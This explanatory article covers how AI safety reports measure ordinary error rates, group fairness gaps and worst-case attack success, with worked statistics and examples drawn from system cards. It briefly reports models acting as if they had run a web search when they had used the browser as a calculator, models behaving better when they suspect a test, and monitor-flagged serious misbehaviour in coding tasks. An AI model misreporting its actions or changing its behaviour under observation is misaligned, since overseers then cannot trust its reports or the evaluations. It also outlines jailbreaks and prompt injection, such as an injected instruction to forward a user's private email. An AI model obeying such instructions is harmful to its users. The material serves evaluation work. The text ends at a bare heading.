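# Separating worst-case adversarial failures from average-case errors in AI safety reports

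## What separates an average-case error from a worst-case adversarial failure?

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes with a model, describing the model's safety tests, safeguards and known limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all publish system cards, while Google mostly publishes what it calls model cards, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on what system cards should contain. The system card that Anthropic released in September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong.

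A company that wants to build on a model checks the model's card for prohibited uses and known weaknesses. According to *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), people also base deployment decisions, regulatory assessments and scientific claims on evaluation results. Anthropic (2026) condenses its cards into short summaries on its website for the general public.

Three kinds of safety result are easy to confuse in these documents: the rate at which a model errs in ordinary use, the difference in error rates between groups of people, and whether someone trying to break the model can succeed. All three tend to appear as percentages, and a model can score well on any one while doing badly on the others.

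### The three quantities

The loss *L(x)* measures how bad the system's response to an input *x* is. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not.

The average-case error rate is the mean loss over a reference distribution *D*, the population of inputs that the result should describe, such as a month of ordinary user requests:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[L(x)]$$

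Average-case error is the chance that the system fails on an input drawn at random from the distribution *D*. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that it can often be estimated simply by drawing a few hundred or a few thousand inputs and calculating the fraction on which the system fails.

The difficulty is choosing *D*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity attack tests, against 59% for an earlier model. Because the test set consists of attacks, this doesn't mean that 8.5% of what people ask Astra leads to a dangerous answer. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes hard cases that OpenAI built around requests its existing models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Even a large and careful benchmark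 has this limit. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) notes that new prompts in the real world need not come from the distribution behind the benchmark.

For equal treatment, the tester computes the same mean separately for each group *g*, using the part of the distribution that belongs to that group, and then compares the results:

$$R_g = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_g}\,[L(x)], \qquad \text{gap} = \max_g R_g - \min_g R_g$$

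The gap is only one of several possible comparisons. Each *R* in it is an average, and the overall average can hide a large difference between groups. If one group sends 5% of the requests and gets errors on 10% of them, while everyone else gets errors on 1% of theirs, the overall error rate is 1.45%.

The adversarial quantity drops the distribution altogether. It starts from a threat model *T*, a statement of who attacks, what they want, what access they have and how much effort they can spend. That statement fixes a set of inputs *A* that the attacker can reach, and the quantity is the largest loss anywhere in the set:

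$$R_{\text{adv}} = \max_{x \in A(T)} L(x)$$

With a loss of 0 or 1, a single reachable failure makes this equal to 1, however rare such failures are among ordinary requests.

Published figures usually mix the maximum with a mean. In a common version, which Carlini and colleagues set out for image classifiers and similar systems, the tester takes natural inputs one at a time, lets the attacker alter each within a fixed limit, records the worst loss and then averages over the inputs:

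$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \text{ near } x} L(x')\Big]$$

An attack success rate for a language model can have the same structure, with forbidden tasks in place of natural inputs and a set number of tries at each. A rate of 2% means that the attacker succeeded on 2% of the tasks the tester chose. It does not mean that 2% of users' requests will go wrong, or that 98% of attackers will give up. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) notes that the image version is an expectation over the data and offers no worst-case guarantee.

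### One failure in 10,000

Suppose a system fails on 1 in 10,000 inputs from ordinary use. Someone who sends it 100 requests has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure, and a tester who draws 1,000 requests at random has a 90% chance of finding no failures. A service with a million requests a day would still produce about 100 failures daily, among people who did nothing to cause them. If each failure is mild, the operator may reasonably accept them.

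Now suppose an attacker learns one of the failing inputs. They have no reason to sample from ordinary use, so they send that input repeatedly, and the system fails every time. The failure rate is 100% on the attacker's own traffic, and the input works just as reliably for anyone they share it with. The system has not changed, and its average-case error rate is still 0.01%. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) describes the same jump for a fault that would occur by accident once in a million times but that an attacker may exploit every time.

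An attacker could submit ordinary, unaltered inputs until one fails, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. This would take 10,000 tries on average, which is little work for a program. Directed search can do much better. On one artificial dataset, they report, an adversary could reliably find errors in a model whose error rate on random test inputs was below 1 in 100 million. Nobody had shown that average error and vulnerability to attack are so tightly linked for real images, let alone for conversation. Still, the result rules out any general assumption that a low enough average error rate leaves an attacker with nothing to find.

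The example depends on the failure being repeatable. Suppose a second system also fails once in 10,000 times, but at random, whatever the input. An attacker has no weak input to find and can only keep trying, with a 63% chance of at least one failure in 10,000 attempts. Language models usually produce their answers with some randomness, so real systems fall somewhere between these two. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, gives a separate view in their paper that, for security, it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models than how much of the input space they fill. The example supports his view, since both systems have the same average error rate but only the first has a failure that an attacker can find and repeat.

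The two kinds of failure may differ in harm as well as frequency, because an attacker picks an input for its effect rather than hitting an error by chance. Carlini and colleagues note that an error on a random input and an error on a chosen one can have different impacts, depending on where people use the system.

Average-case and worst-case performance do not have to improve together. Qi and colleagues cite work on image classifiers in which a defence that attackers had bypassed still made the classifier more robust to common, accidental distortions. Conversely, Gilmer and colleagues found many papers in which defences against small malicious changes raised the error rate on ordinary test images.

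### Threat models and safeguards

Carlini and colleagues ask anyone who claims that a system resists attack to specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without these details, they argue, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker with unlimited powers could refute it by rewriting the model.

Gilmer and colleagues show how much the specification matters. The best defended classifier of handwritten digits at the time had withstood many attacks under its designers' rules, which limited how much an attacker could change each pixel. Gilmer and colleagues removed that limit and required only that a person should still see the same digit. One such attack reduced the classifier's robustness to 0%. Another, which needed no access to the classifier's inner workings, found an error after a median of six queries. The earlier robustness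 results and these failures are both correct, but for different sets *A*. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) state the general rule that evidence of robustness under one type of change does not establish it under another.

Readers can also use the formula to check published results. Giving the attacker more options enlarges *A*, which cannot lower the maximum. If a developer reports better resistance to a stronger attacker than to a weaker one, the most likely explanation is that the stronger attack was badly run. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern hardness inversion and found it in published work.

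Reports on language models mostly cover two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to give help it should refuse. A prompt injection is instructions, often hidden in a web page or document the model reads, that are meant to override those of the people the model works for. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection rather than the attacker, although OpenAI also uses "direct" prompt injection for attempts by users to override a developer's instructions.

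A reader also needs to know which safeguards the attacker faced. Safeguards are protections around a model, such as classifiers that block unsafe requests or answers. OpenAI describes its own as layers that include refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and detection of misuse afterwards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one underlying model in two forms with different levels of safeguards, so the same attack could succeed on one product and fail on the other. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in the Astra card on the model without its production safeguards, so the results describe the bare model rather than the finished product. OpenAI says these tests measure only one layer of protection.

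### Why "worst case" means the worst found

Nobody can compute the maximum for a modern language model, because nobody can try every prompt. A tester tries some of them and reports the worst outcome. The true maximum is at least that bad and may be worse:

$$\max_{x \in \text{inputs tried}} L(x) \;\le\; R_{\text{adv}}$$

A random sample may overstate or understate the mean, but the likely error shrinks at a known rate as the sample grows. A search for the worst case can only underestimate how bad it is, and the search gives no measure of how much it missed. In image classification, Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later, better attacks showed to be less robust than their inventors had reported.

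More random testing does little to expose worst-case failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing any failure. They recommend adaptive attackers, who study the particular defence and change their methods to suit it. Their ideal adversary spends as long as the best attack requires, but real testers have deadlines. When they wrote, mathematical proofs of robustness existed for some image classifiers, but those proofs covered only specific examples and small changes to them.

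A usable worst-case figure therefore describes how far a certain kind of attacker got with certain access and a certain number of tries. The Astra card has a measure of this form, in which the model succeeds at a budget of *n* attempts only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all *n*. The figure should also come with the technical details of the attack, because they can change the result. When Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one small model under several reasonable configurations, the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

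### Origins of the distinction

Other industries distinguished accidents from attacks long before AI developers had to. In aviation, according to Qi and colleagues, safety work covers equipment standards and operating procedures, security work covers passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors, and different experts are in charge of each. Working to prevent accidents does not reliably lead people to consider attackers. For example, American medical device makers already had to manage safety risks when the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 to make sure they also considered cybersecurity.

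In computer science, Anderson and Needham's classic 1995 paper *Programming Satan's Computer* contrasts programming a machine on which things go wrong by accident, which it calls Murphy's computer, with programming one controlled by an intelligent and malicious opponent. The paper discusses protocols that computers use to establish identity and share secret keys, often by exchanging only two to five messages. Although experts had published and studied these protocols, serious flaws went unnoticed for 12 years in one and for 17 years in another, which Needham had helped to design.

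*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives a simpler illustration. A checksum, a short number computed from a message, lets the recipient notice if noise on the line has garbled the text. It is useless against someone who alters the message on purpose, because they can compute a new checksum to match unless doing so requires a secret key.

The demand for explicit threat models in machine learning grew out of frustration with research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. By 2018 researchers had published dozens of defences against them, but Gilmer and colleagues complained that most of these papers dealt with toy games that matched no real security problem. They also insisted that an example is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, whatever the input looks like. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published a checklist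 for testing defences, with a precise threat model near the top.

Early reports on large language models made little use of this distinction. Qi and colleagues searched a 2023 technical report from Meta and found 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security", and none of the five concerned attacks on AI. Usage still varies, and some authors now use "AI safety" to cover deliberate misuse as well as accidents.

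The boundary between average-case errors and adversarial failures is not always clear. Qi and colleagues point to casual users who give a model hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. Once a working jailbreak circulates online, thousands of these users will paste it in, so an input that an attacker discovered becomes part of ordinary traffic that a reference distribution drawn up a month earlier would not include.

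## How is the rate of ordinary errors measured?

To estimate an average-case error rate, a tester chooses a population of inputs, draws a random sample from it, grades the system's answers and calculates how far the sample's error rate could be from the population's. Only the last step has a standard formula, and its result can be misleading if any of the first three steps was done badly.

For a chatbot, the obvious population to sample is what its users type, but the tester must still pick a period, because traffic changes from month to month, and decide whether to include business customers. The tester must also choose between sampling conversations, which gives an exchange of 50 messages the same weight as a single question, and sampling messages, which gives it 50 times as much.

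### The margin of error

If the system fails on a share *p̂* of *n* independent inputs, the standard error of that share is:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate. If testers repeated the test many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. For example, 40 failures in 2,000 answers give a rate of 2%, a standard error of 0.31 percentage points and an interval from 1.4% to 2.6%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score, but developers often don't.

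This interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval and found many unreliable in small samples. Two alternatives, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian one, contained the true value about as often as they should.

The problem persists in much larger samples when failures are rare, because the simple formula's accuracy depends on the number of failures as well as the number of answers. If 100,000 answers include nine failures, the simple formula gives an interval from 3.1 to 14.9 per 100,000, and Wilson's gives 4.7 to 17.1. If there are no failures, the simple formula wrongly gives a margin of error of zero.

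### Related test items

The formula also assumes that test items are independent of each other. Many tests break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or by translating one question into several languages. A model that misreads the passage tends to get all the related questions wrong, so each extra question adds less information than an unrelated one would.

Miller's correction takes account of how items in the same cluster vary together. For each cluster *c*, subtract the test's average score from the score of every item in the cluster and add up the differences to get a total, *d<sub>c</sub>*. In a large test, the corrected standard error is approximately:

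$$SE_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c d_c^{\,2}}$$

When items in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, their deviations from the average score add up and the standard error grows. When the items are unrelated, the deviations partly cancel and the corrected standard error is close to the simple one. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the simple one, which made the test about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test the ratio was only 1.10, so testers need to calculate the correction for each test.

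In a safety test, ten rewordings of one dangerous request form a cluster, as do ten answers to the same request. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise but cannot make up for having too few questions. In an example from Miller where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, repeats can remove at most two-thirds of the variance.

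### Errors in the grading

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers, so developers have language models grade them. These graders make mistakes, and the confidence interval doesn't include them. Suppose that the true failure rate is *p*, the grader catches a share *s* of the failures, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the acceptable answers. The measured rate is then:

$$q = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

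When failures are rare, false alarms can make up most of the measured failure rate. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 acceptable answers will report about 19 failures per 100,000, of which about 10 are false alarms. If a new model halves the true rate, the measured rate falls only to about 14.5, so a 50% improvement looks like 24%. A larger sample would only make the tester more confident in the wrong number. Having people check a sample of the flagged answers would expose the false alarms, but missed failures are harder to find because they are scattered among a very large number of acceptable answers.

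### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, estimates how often a new model will produce prohibited content in ordinary use. OpenAI applied the method, which it calls deployment simulation, to GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three models in the card. It has four steps:

1. OpenAI draws a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, and removes the last answer from each.
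2. GPT-5.6 Sol writes a new last answer.
3. An automated grader labels the new answers for each type of prohibited content.
4. OpenAI compares the resulting rates with those from a second simulation, in which GPT-5.5 writes the last answers again.

OpenAI runs the second simulation because a simulation never quite matches the live service. If it compared the new model's simulated answers with the old model's real ones, it could mistake a flaw in the simulation for a difference between the models.

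OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. It expected about as many violations overall as with GPT-5.5 and found two significant changes. Prohibited sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, while prohibited responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI concluded that the increase in sexual content did not materially change the model's overall risk.

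OpenAI used a two-sided Fisher exact test to pick out these changes. The test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models had the same true rate. OpenAI counted a change as significant if this probability was below 0.1. For example, 50 violations in one set of 100,000 turns and 70 in another would give a probability of about 0.08, which is below OpenAI's threshold but above the stricter 0.05 that many scientists use.

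OpenAI did not correct for testing 11 categories at once. A threshold of 0.1 could therefore produce about one false alarm on average even if nothing had changed, so either of the two changes could easily be chance. A loose threshold is still defensible for a safety check, where missing a real increase may be worse than investigating a false one.

The card also gives a median simulation error of a factor of 1.2. OpenAI measured this by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and comparing the results with the answers users had received. With that error, a simulated rate of 8.6 could correspond to a real rate of about 7 to 10. Half the categories had errors above the median, and the larger errors were mostly in the rarer categories. The figure also does not account for changes in what users ask once the new model is released.

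### How accurate the forecasts have been

A better check is to make a forecast, release the model and measure what happens. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million conversations from four models, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. With that error, a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be forecast as about 15 or about 7 per 100,000.

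For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes, although it had improved the simulation after the model's release. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. They beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these categories, but nobody knows before release which ones they will be.

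The method was better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in prohibited content, compared with 7 for OpenAI's challenging-prompt benchmark.

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and live systems. They estimate that without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a simulator more easily than they can predict users.

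These comparisons do not test the graders' accuracy. The team applied the same automated graders before and after release, so a grader that missed half of all violations would miss half in both sets, and the forecast would still look accurate. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviour. It also could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since then.

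### Missing conversations and changing traffic

OpenAI based the GPT-5.6 forecasts only on conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it left out conversations that included images or other media. The research study also omitted temporary chats, business accounts, coding sessions and traffic from outside software that calls the model. Even if an estimate is accurate for the remaining conversations, it may be wrong for a company that plans to build the model into its own product.

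Usage also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than between successive models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. They suggest using the most recent conversations available, but even those cannot show what people will ask of a model with new capabilities.

The team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to see how much the choice of population matters. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Outside auditors, who have no access to OpenAI's records, could therefore get a rough estimate from public data.

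Very rare failures remain out of reach. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested, which would make the measured error rate too low. Simulations built from real conversations should arouse less suspicion than artificial tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

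That close match may not hold for newer models or other kinds of work. In September 2026, OpenAI reported simulating GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 tasks and by Sol in 73, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

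Astra's greater suspicion that it was being tested could explain that gap. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison on tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes suspicion a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

### Benchmarks and flagged conversations

An accuracy benchmark is usually a fixed list of questions with known answers. Miller calculates a confidence interval for the score by treating the questions as a random draw from a larger, hypothetical pool of similar ones. A score on competition mathematics therefore estimates accuracy only on similar competition problems. However narrow the interval, a developer can't use it to estimate how often the model will be wrong about a user's tax return.

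OpenAI also tests for hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact, on real conversations in which users flagged an error by an earlier model. Because the conversations were selected for errors, OpenAI expects error rates on them to be much higher than in ordinary use. The set omits errors that users didn't notice, which may be more harmful.

Testing on past failures can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each get 5% of questions wrong, but never the same questions. On a test set made up of the first model's errors, the first model fails every time and the second never does, although they are equally accurate. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer factual errors overall on the same conversations.

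## Is fairness an average or a worst case?

Each group's error rate is an average, but a fairness test often focuses on the group with the highest rate. Fairness is therefore usually measured as a worst case over groups, which is different from a worst case over inputs.

Suppose a company tests a customer-service assistant on 10,000 ordinary requests in four languages:

| Language | Requests | Errors | Error rate | Accuracy |
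|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,000 | 70 | 1% | 99% |
| Spanish | 2,000 | 40 | 2% | 98% |
| Polish | 800 | 40 | 5% | 95% |
| Somali | 200 | 24 | 12% | 88% |
| All | 10,000 | 174 | 1.7% | 98.3% |

The overall accuracy of 98.3% looks good, but about one in eight requests in Somali gets a wrong answer.

The mean gap is the average difference in error rate over all pairs of groups. With *m* groups, it is:

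$$\text{mean gap} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{g<h} |R_g - R_h|$$

The six pairs in the table differ by 1, 4, 11, 3, 10 and 7 percentage points, so the mean gap is 6 points. The largest gap is 11 points, between English and Somali. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy of the group with the highest error rate, and here it is 88%.

These measures can move in different directions. If the English error rate doubled to 2%, the largest gap would shrink to 10 points even though nobody was better off. Worst-group accuracy would stay at 88%, but it would also be 88% if all four groups had a 12% error rate and there was no inequality. The overall average is the least informative of the four measures. An update that halved the English errors to 35 and raised the Somali errors to 40 would increase overall accuracy to 98.5% while cutting worst-group accuracy to 80%. Reports can avoid choosing between the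 measures by publishing the whole table.

### The worst mix of groups

Sagawa and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), give a precise sense in which worst-group error is a worst case. Suppose an opponent can set each group's share of the traffic, *q<sub>g</sub>*, but cannot choose which requests the group's members send. The opponent does the most damage by giving all the traffic to the group with the highest error rate:

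$$\max_{q}\sum_g q_g R_g = \max_g R_g$$

The customer-service assistant has an average error rate of 1.7%. Its worst-group error rate is 12%, which occurs when the mix of requests is 100% Somali. Its adversarial error rate is 100%, because someone who could also choose the individual requests, and knew one that reliably fails, could send only that request.

How finely the tester divides the population determines where the worst-group figure falls between those extremes. If everyone is in one group, the figure equals the overall average. If every possible request is its own group, the figure equals the largest loss on anything users might send. An attacker could still cause a larger loss with inputs that no ordinary user would send.

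Sagawa and colleagues also trained models to minimise the largest loss of any group instead of the average loss. They found that good results for the worst group in training did not necessarily carry over to new data. A large neural network can fit nearly all its training examples, including those from a small group, without learning anything that helps with new requests from that group. The gap between training and test results was large unless the researchers used enough regularisation, a set of techniques that discourage this kind of memorising. A developer that trains for fairness therefore still needs to measure it on new data.

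### Searching for a failing subgroup

A system can have the same error rate for every listed group but very different error rates for combinations of those groups. Suppose users divide evenly into younger women, older women, younger men and older men. The error rate is 1% for younger women and older men, and 9% for older women and younger men. Women, men, younger users and older users all have an error rate of 5%, so a tester who checks sex and age separately will find no gap.

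Kearns and colleagues, in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), studied this problem for systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as approving loans. The name comes from gerrymandering, which means drawing electoral districts to favour one party. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later experiments found that common fairness methods often equalised results for single attributes but left substantial violations for combinations of attributes.

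Kearns and colleagues require the approval rate in every subgroup *g* from a large collection to be close to the overall rate. If *D* = 1 means approval and *γ* is the tolerance, the condition is:

$$\Pr[x \in g]\;\cdot\;\big|\Pr[D=1] - \Pr[D=1 \mid x \in g]\big| \;\le\; \gamma$$

The first factor is the subgroup's share of the population. A 10-point difference for 2% of people counts the same as a 1-point difference for 20%. With this weighting, an auditor doesn't have to vouch for subgroups too small to measure, but a system can pass even if a very small group suffers a severe disparity.

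There may be far too many subgroups to check one by one. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfair one is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance when there may be no perfect rule. For example, suppose a lender approves half of all applicants but only 30% of a subgroup that makes up a fifth of them. Someone who guessed that the lender rejects everyone in the subgroup and approves everyone else would be right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. An auditor can therefore use an unfair subgroup to predict decisions, and can use a successful predictor to find an unfair subgroup. This learning problem is hard in the worst case, but standard machine learning methods often handle it well in practice.

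Kearns and colleagues turned the search into a game. An Auditor looks for the subgroup with the worst violation, a Learner adjusts the system to reduce it, and the two repeat. If each can solve its own learning problem, the game converges on the best combination of classifiers that meets the fairness condition.

This is a lot like testing a system against an adaptive attacker. The Auditor looks for weaknesses and responds to each change, but it may miss some, so finding none does not prove that the system is fair. However, the Auditor only chooses which people to examine, and those people send ordinary inputs for their own reasons, not to cause harm. The harm still depends on how many people are in the subgroup and how often the system fails them, whereas an attacker can cause even a rare failure at will.

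The two searches also produce different kinds of evidence. A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but a high error rate in one of many subgroups may only be due to chance in sampling.

### Paired prompts and names

Chatbots mostly help people with tasks such as writing, so there is often no approval rate to compare. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) developed a test of fairness towards the chatbot's own users, rather than towards people whose applications an institution judges with AI. They compared answers to the same requests from users with different apparent demographic characteristics and had a language model look for harmful stereotypes. Human ratings supported the language model's judgements. The study covered six OpenAI models, 66 tasks, two genders and four races.

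*Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (2023), a survey, calls this idea counterfactual fairness. The tester considers how the response would change if a sensitive attribute were different. Because both users make the same request, a difference in the answers cannot come from the groups wanting different things. But the test misses problems with the requests a group actually makes, so the customer-service assistant could ignore names completely and still serve its Somali speakers badly.

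OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) reports a gender-only version of this test. A user gives a name more common among men or among women, such as Brian or Ashley, and then asks for something, such as a fairy tale. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rates the answers for harmful differences in stereotypes. The test has more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because they produced high rates of bias in another older model, GPT-4o-mini.

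OpenAI describes these prompts as ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic and divides the measured score by 10 to estimate the expected difference in biased answers between male and female names. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.0101, compared with 0.0072 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.0093 for GPT-5.2 Instant. In OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, four of the company's larger models scored from 0.0088 to 0.0128.

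OpenAI found no statistically meaningful difference in gender stereotyping between the Instant models because their confidence intervals overlapped. Overlap is a weak test, since two 95% intervals can overlap even when a direct comparison would find a significant difference. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would be more sensitive, because they all answered the same prompts. The results are weaker evidence of how much stereotyping users encounter than of whether the models differ, because the estimate for users depends on the factor of 10. If the prompts were only five times as difficult as ordinary traffic, the score for GPT-5.5 Instant would be 0.0202. The test provides no evidence about race, age or disability.

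### Bias questions and political views

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). In one question, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old attend a book club, and the model must say which one was forgetful. In the ambiguous version, the right answer is that nobody can tell. A second version adds details showing that it was the 22-year-old.

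Mythos 5.1 answered 100% of the ambiguous questions and 89.9% of the clear ones correctly. The benchmark's bias score is positive if errors lean towards social stereotypes and negative if they lean away from them. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.03% on ambiguous questions and −0.91% on clear ones. The negative score means the model was slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the correct answer would have confirmed a stereotype.

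A bias score near zero is only reassuring alongside high accuracy. A model that always answered "cannot be determined" would show no bias and get every ambiguous question right, but it would get every clear question wrong. Mythos 5.1 is far from doing this, and it answers clear questions more accurately than its predecessor, Mythos 5, which scored 84.1%. These results are good evidence that the model does not fall back on stereotypes when the facts are missing.

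Anthropic gives only overall figures for a benchmark that covers age, race, gender, disability and socioeconomic status, among other attributes, so the figures don't show how the worst-off group fares. Biases in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, a score of 5% on age questions and −5% on an equal number of disability questions would average zero.

Political even-handedness tests compare viewpoints instead of groups of users. Anthropic's has 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political perspectives on 150 topics. A Claude model judges whether the two answers to each pair are comparable in depth and quality. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The refusal rate fell from 5.1% to 2.1%, so the improvement did not come from refusing more often. If the score is the share of pairs that passed,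 about 23 pairs failed. Those failures could be scattered across the test or include every pair on two topics.

The choice of grader matters because people disagree about what political bias is. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, OpenAI has its own test of 500 prompts and considers the definition an open research problem. Fortune (2025) reported that when Anthropic ran its test on several companies' models in November 2025, scores ranged from 66% for Meta's Llama 4 to 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 graded 250 of the prompts. The two graders' results differed most for Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

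### Evidence for a claim of equal treatment

The smallest group usually limits what a tester can conclude. With 24 errors in 200 Somali requests, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate runs from about 8% to 17%. This interval is narrow enough to show that the assistant does worse in Somali than in English, but too wide to show whether a small fix has worked. A tester needs about 1,140 cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 4% at the usual 5% significance threshold. A random sample would need about 57,000 requests to include that many in Somali, so testers can use fewer requests if they sample small groups more heavily.

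Combining attributes makes the shortage much worse. Five attributes with four values each produce 1,024 combinations, so a test of 10,000 conversations would average fewer than ten per combination.

Grading also needs to be equally accurate for every group. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that training for the worst group can go wrong if that group's labels are much noisier than the others'. Noisy grades can distort a test in the same way. If 2% of the assistant's Somali answers were wrong, a grader that caught 90% of those errors but also flagged 10% of the good answers would report an error rate of about 12%. Somali speakers should therefore check a sample of the grades before the company tries to fix the assistant.

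The tester should also choose the groups before seeing the results and explain the choice. If the company combined Polish and Somali into "other languages", worst-group accuracy would rise from 88% to 93.6% without any change to the assistant. Groups that discrimination law protects are an obvious place to start, but a product may also fail people because of their language, dialect or device.

Testing many groups makes false alarms likely. Suppose a system's true error rate is 2% for each of 100 groups, and the tester draws 200 cases from each. There is an 87% chance that at least one group will have a measured error rate of 4.5% or more. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 100 comparisons, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0005, which raises the number of cases needed to detect a difference between 2% and 4%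 from about 1,140 to about 2,700 per group.

It often takes less work to search for failing groups in one half of the data and test only the suspicious ones on the other half. If a group's high error rate was due to chance, it will usually return to about 2% in the second half, while a real problem should appear again.

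## How is resistance to attack measured?

Developers usually report resistance to attack as an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker gets the forbidden result. A scenario pairs a task with a harm that the attacker tries to cause. For example, the task may be summarising a user's email and the harm forwarding private messages to a stranger.

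The measured rate depends heavily on the test setup. For prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, published rates range from 0% to 63%. These figures can all be correct because they describe different attackers, tasks and numbers of attempts.

### What the attacker knows

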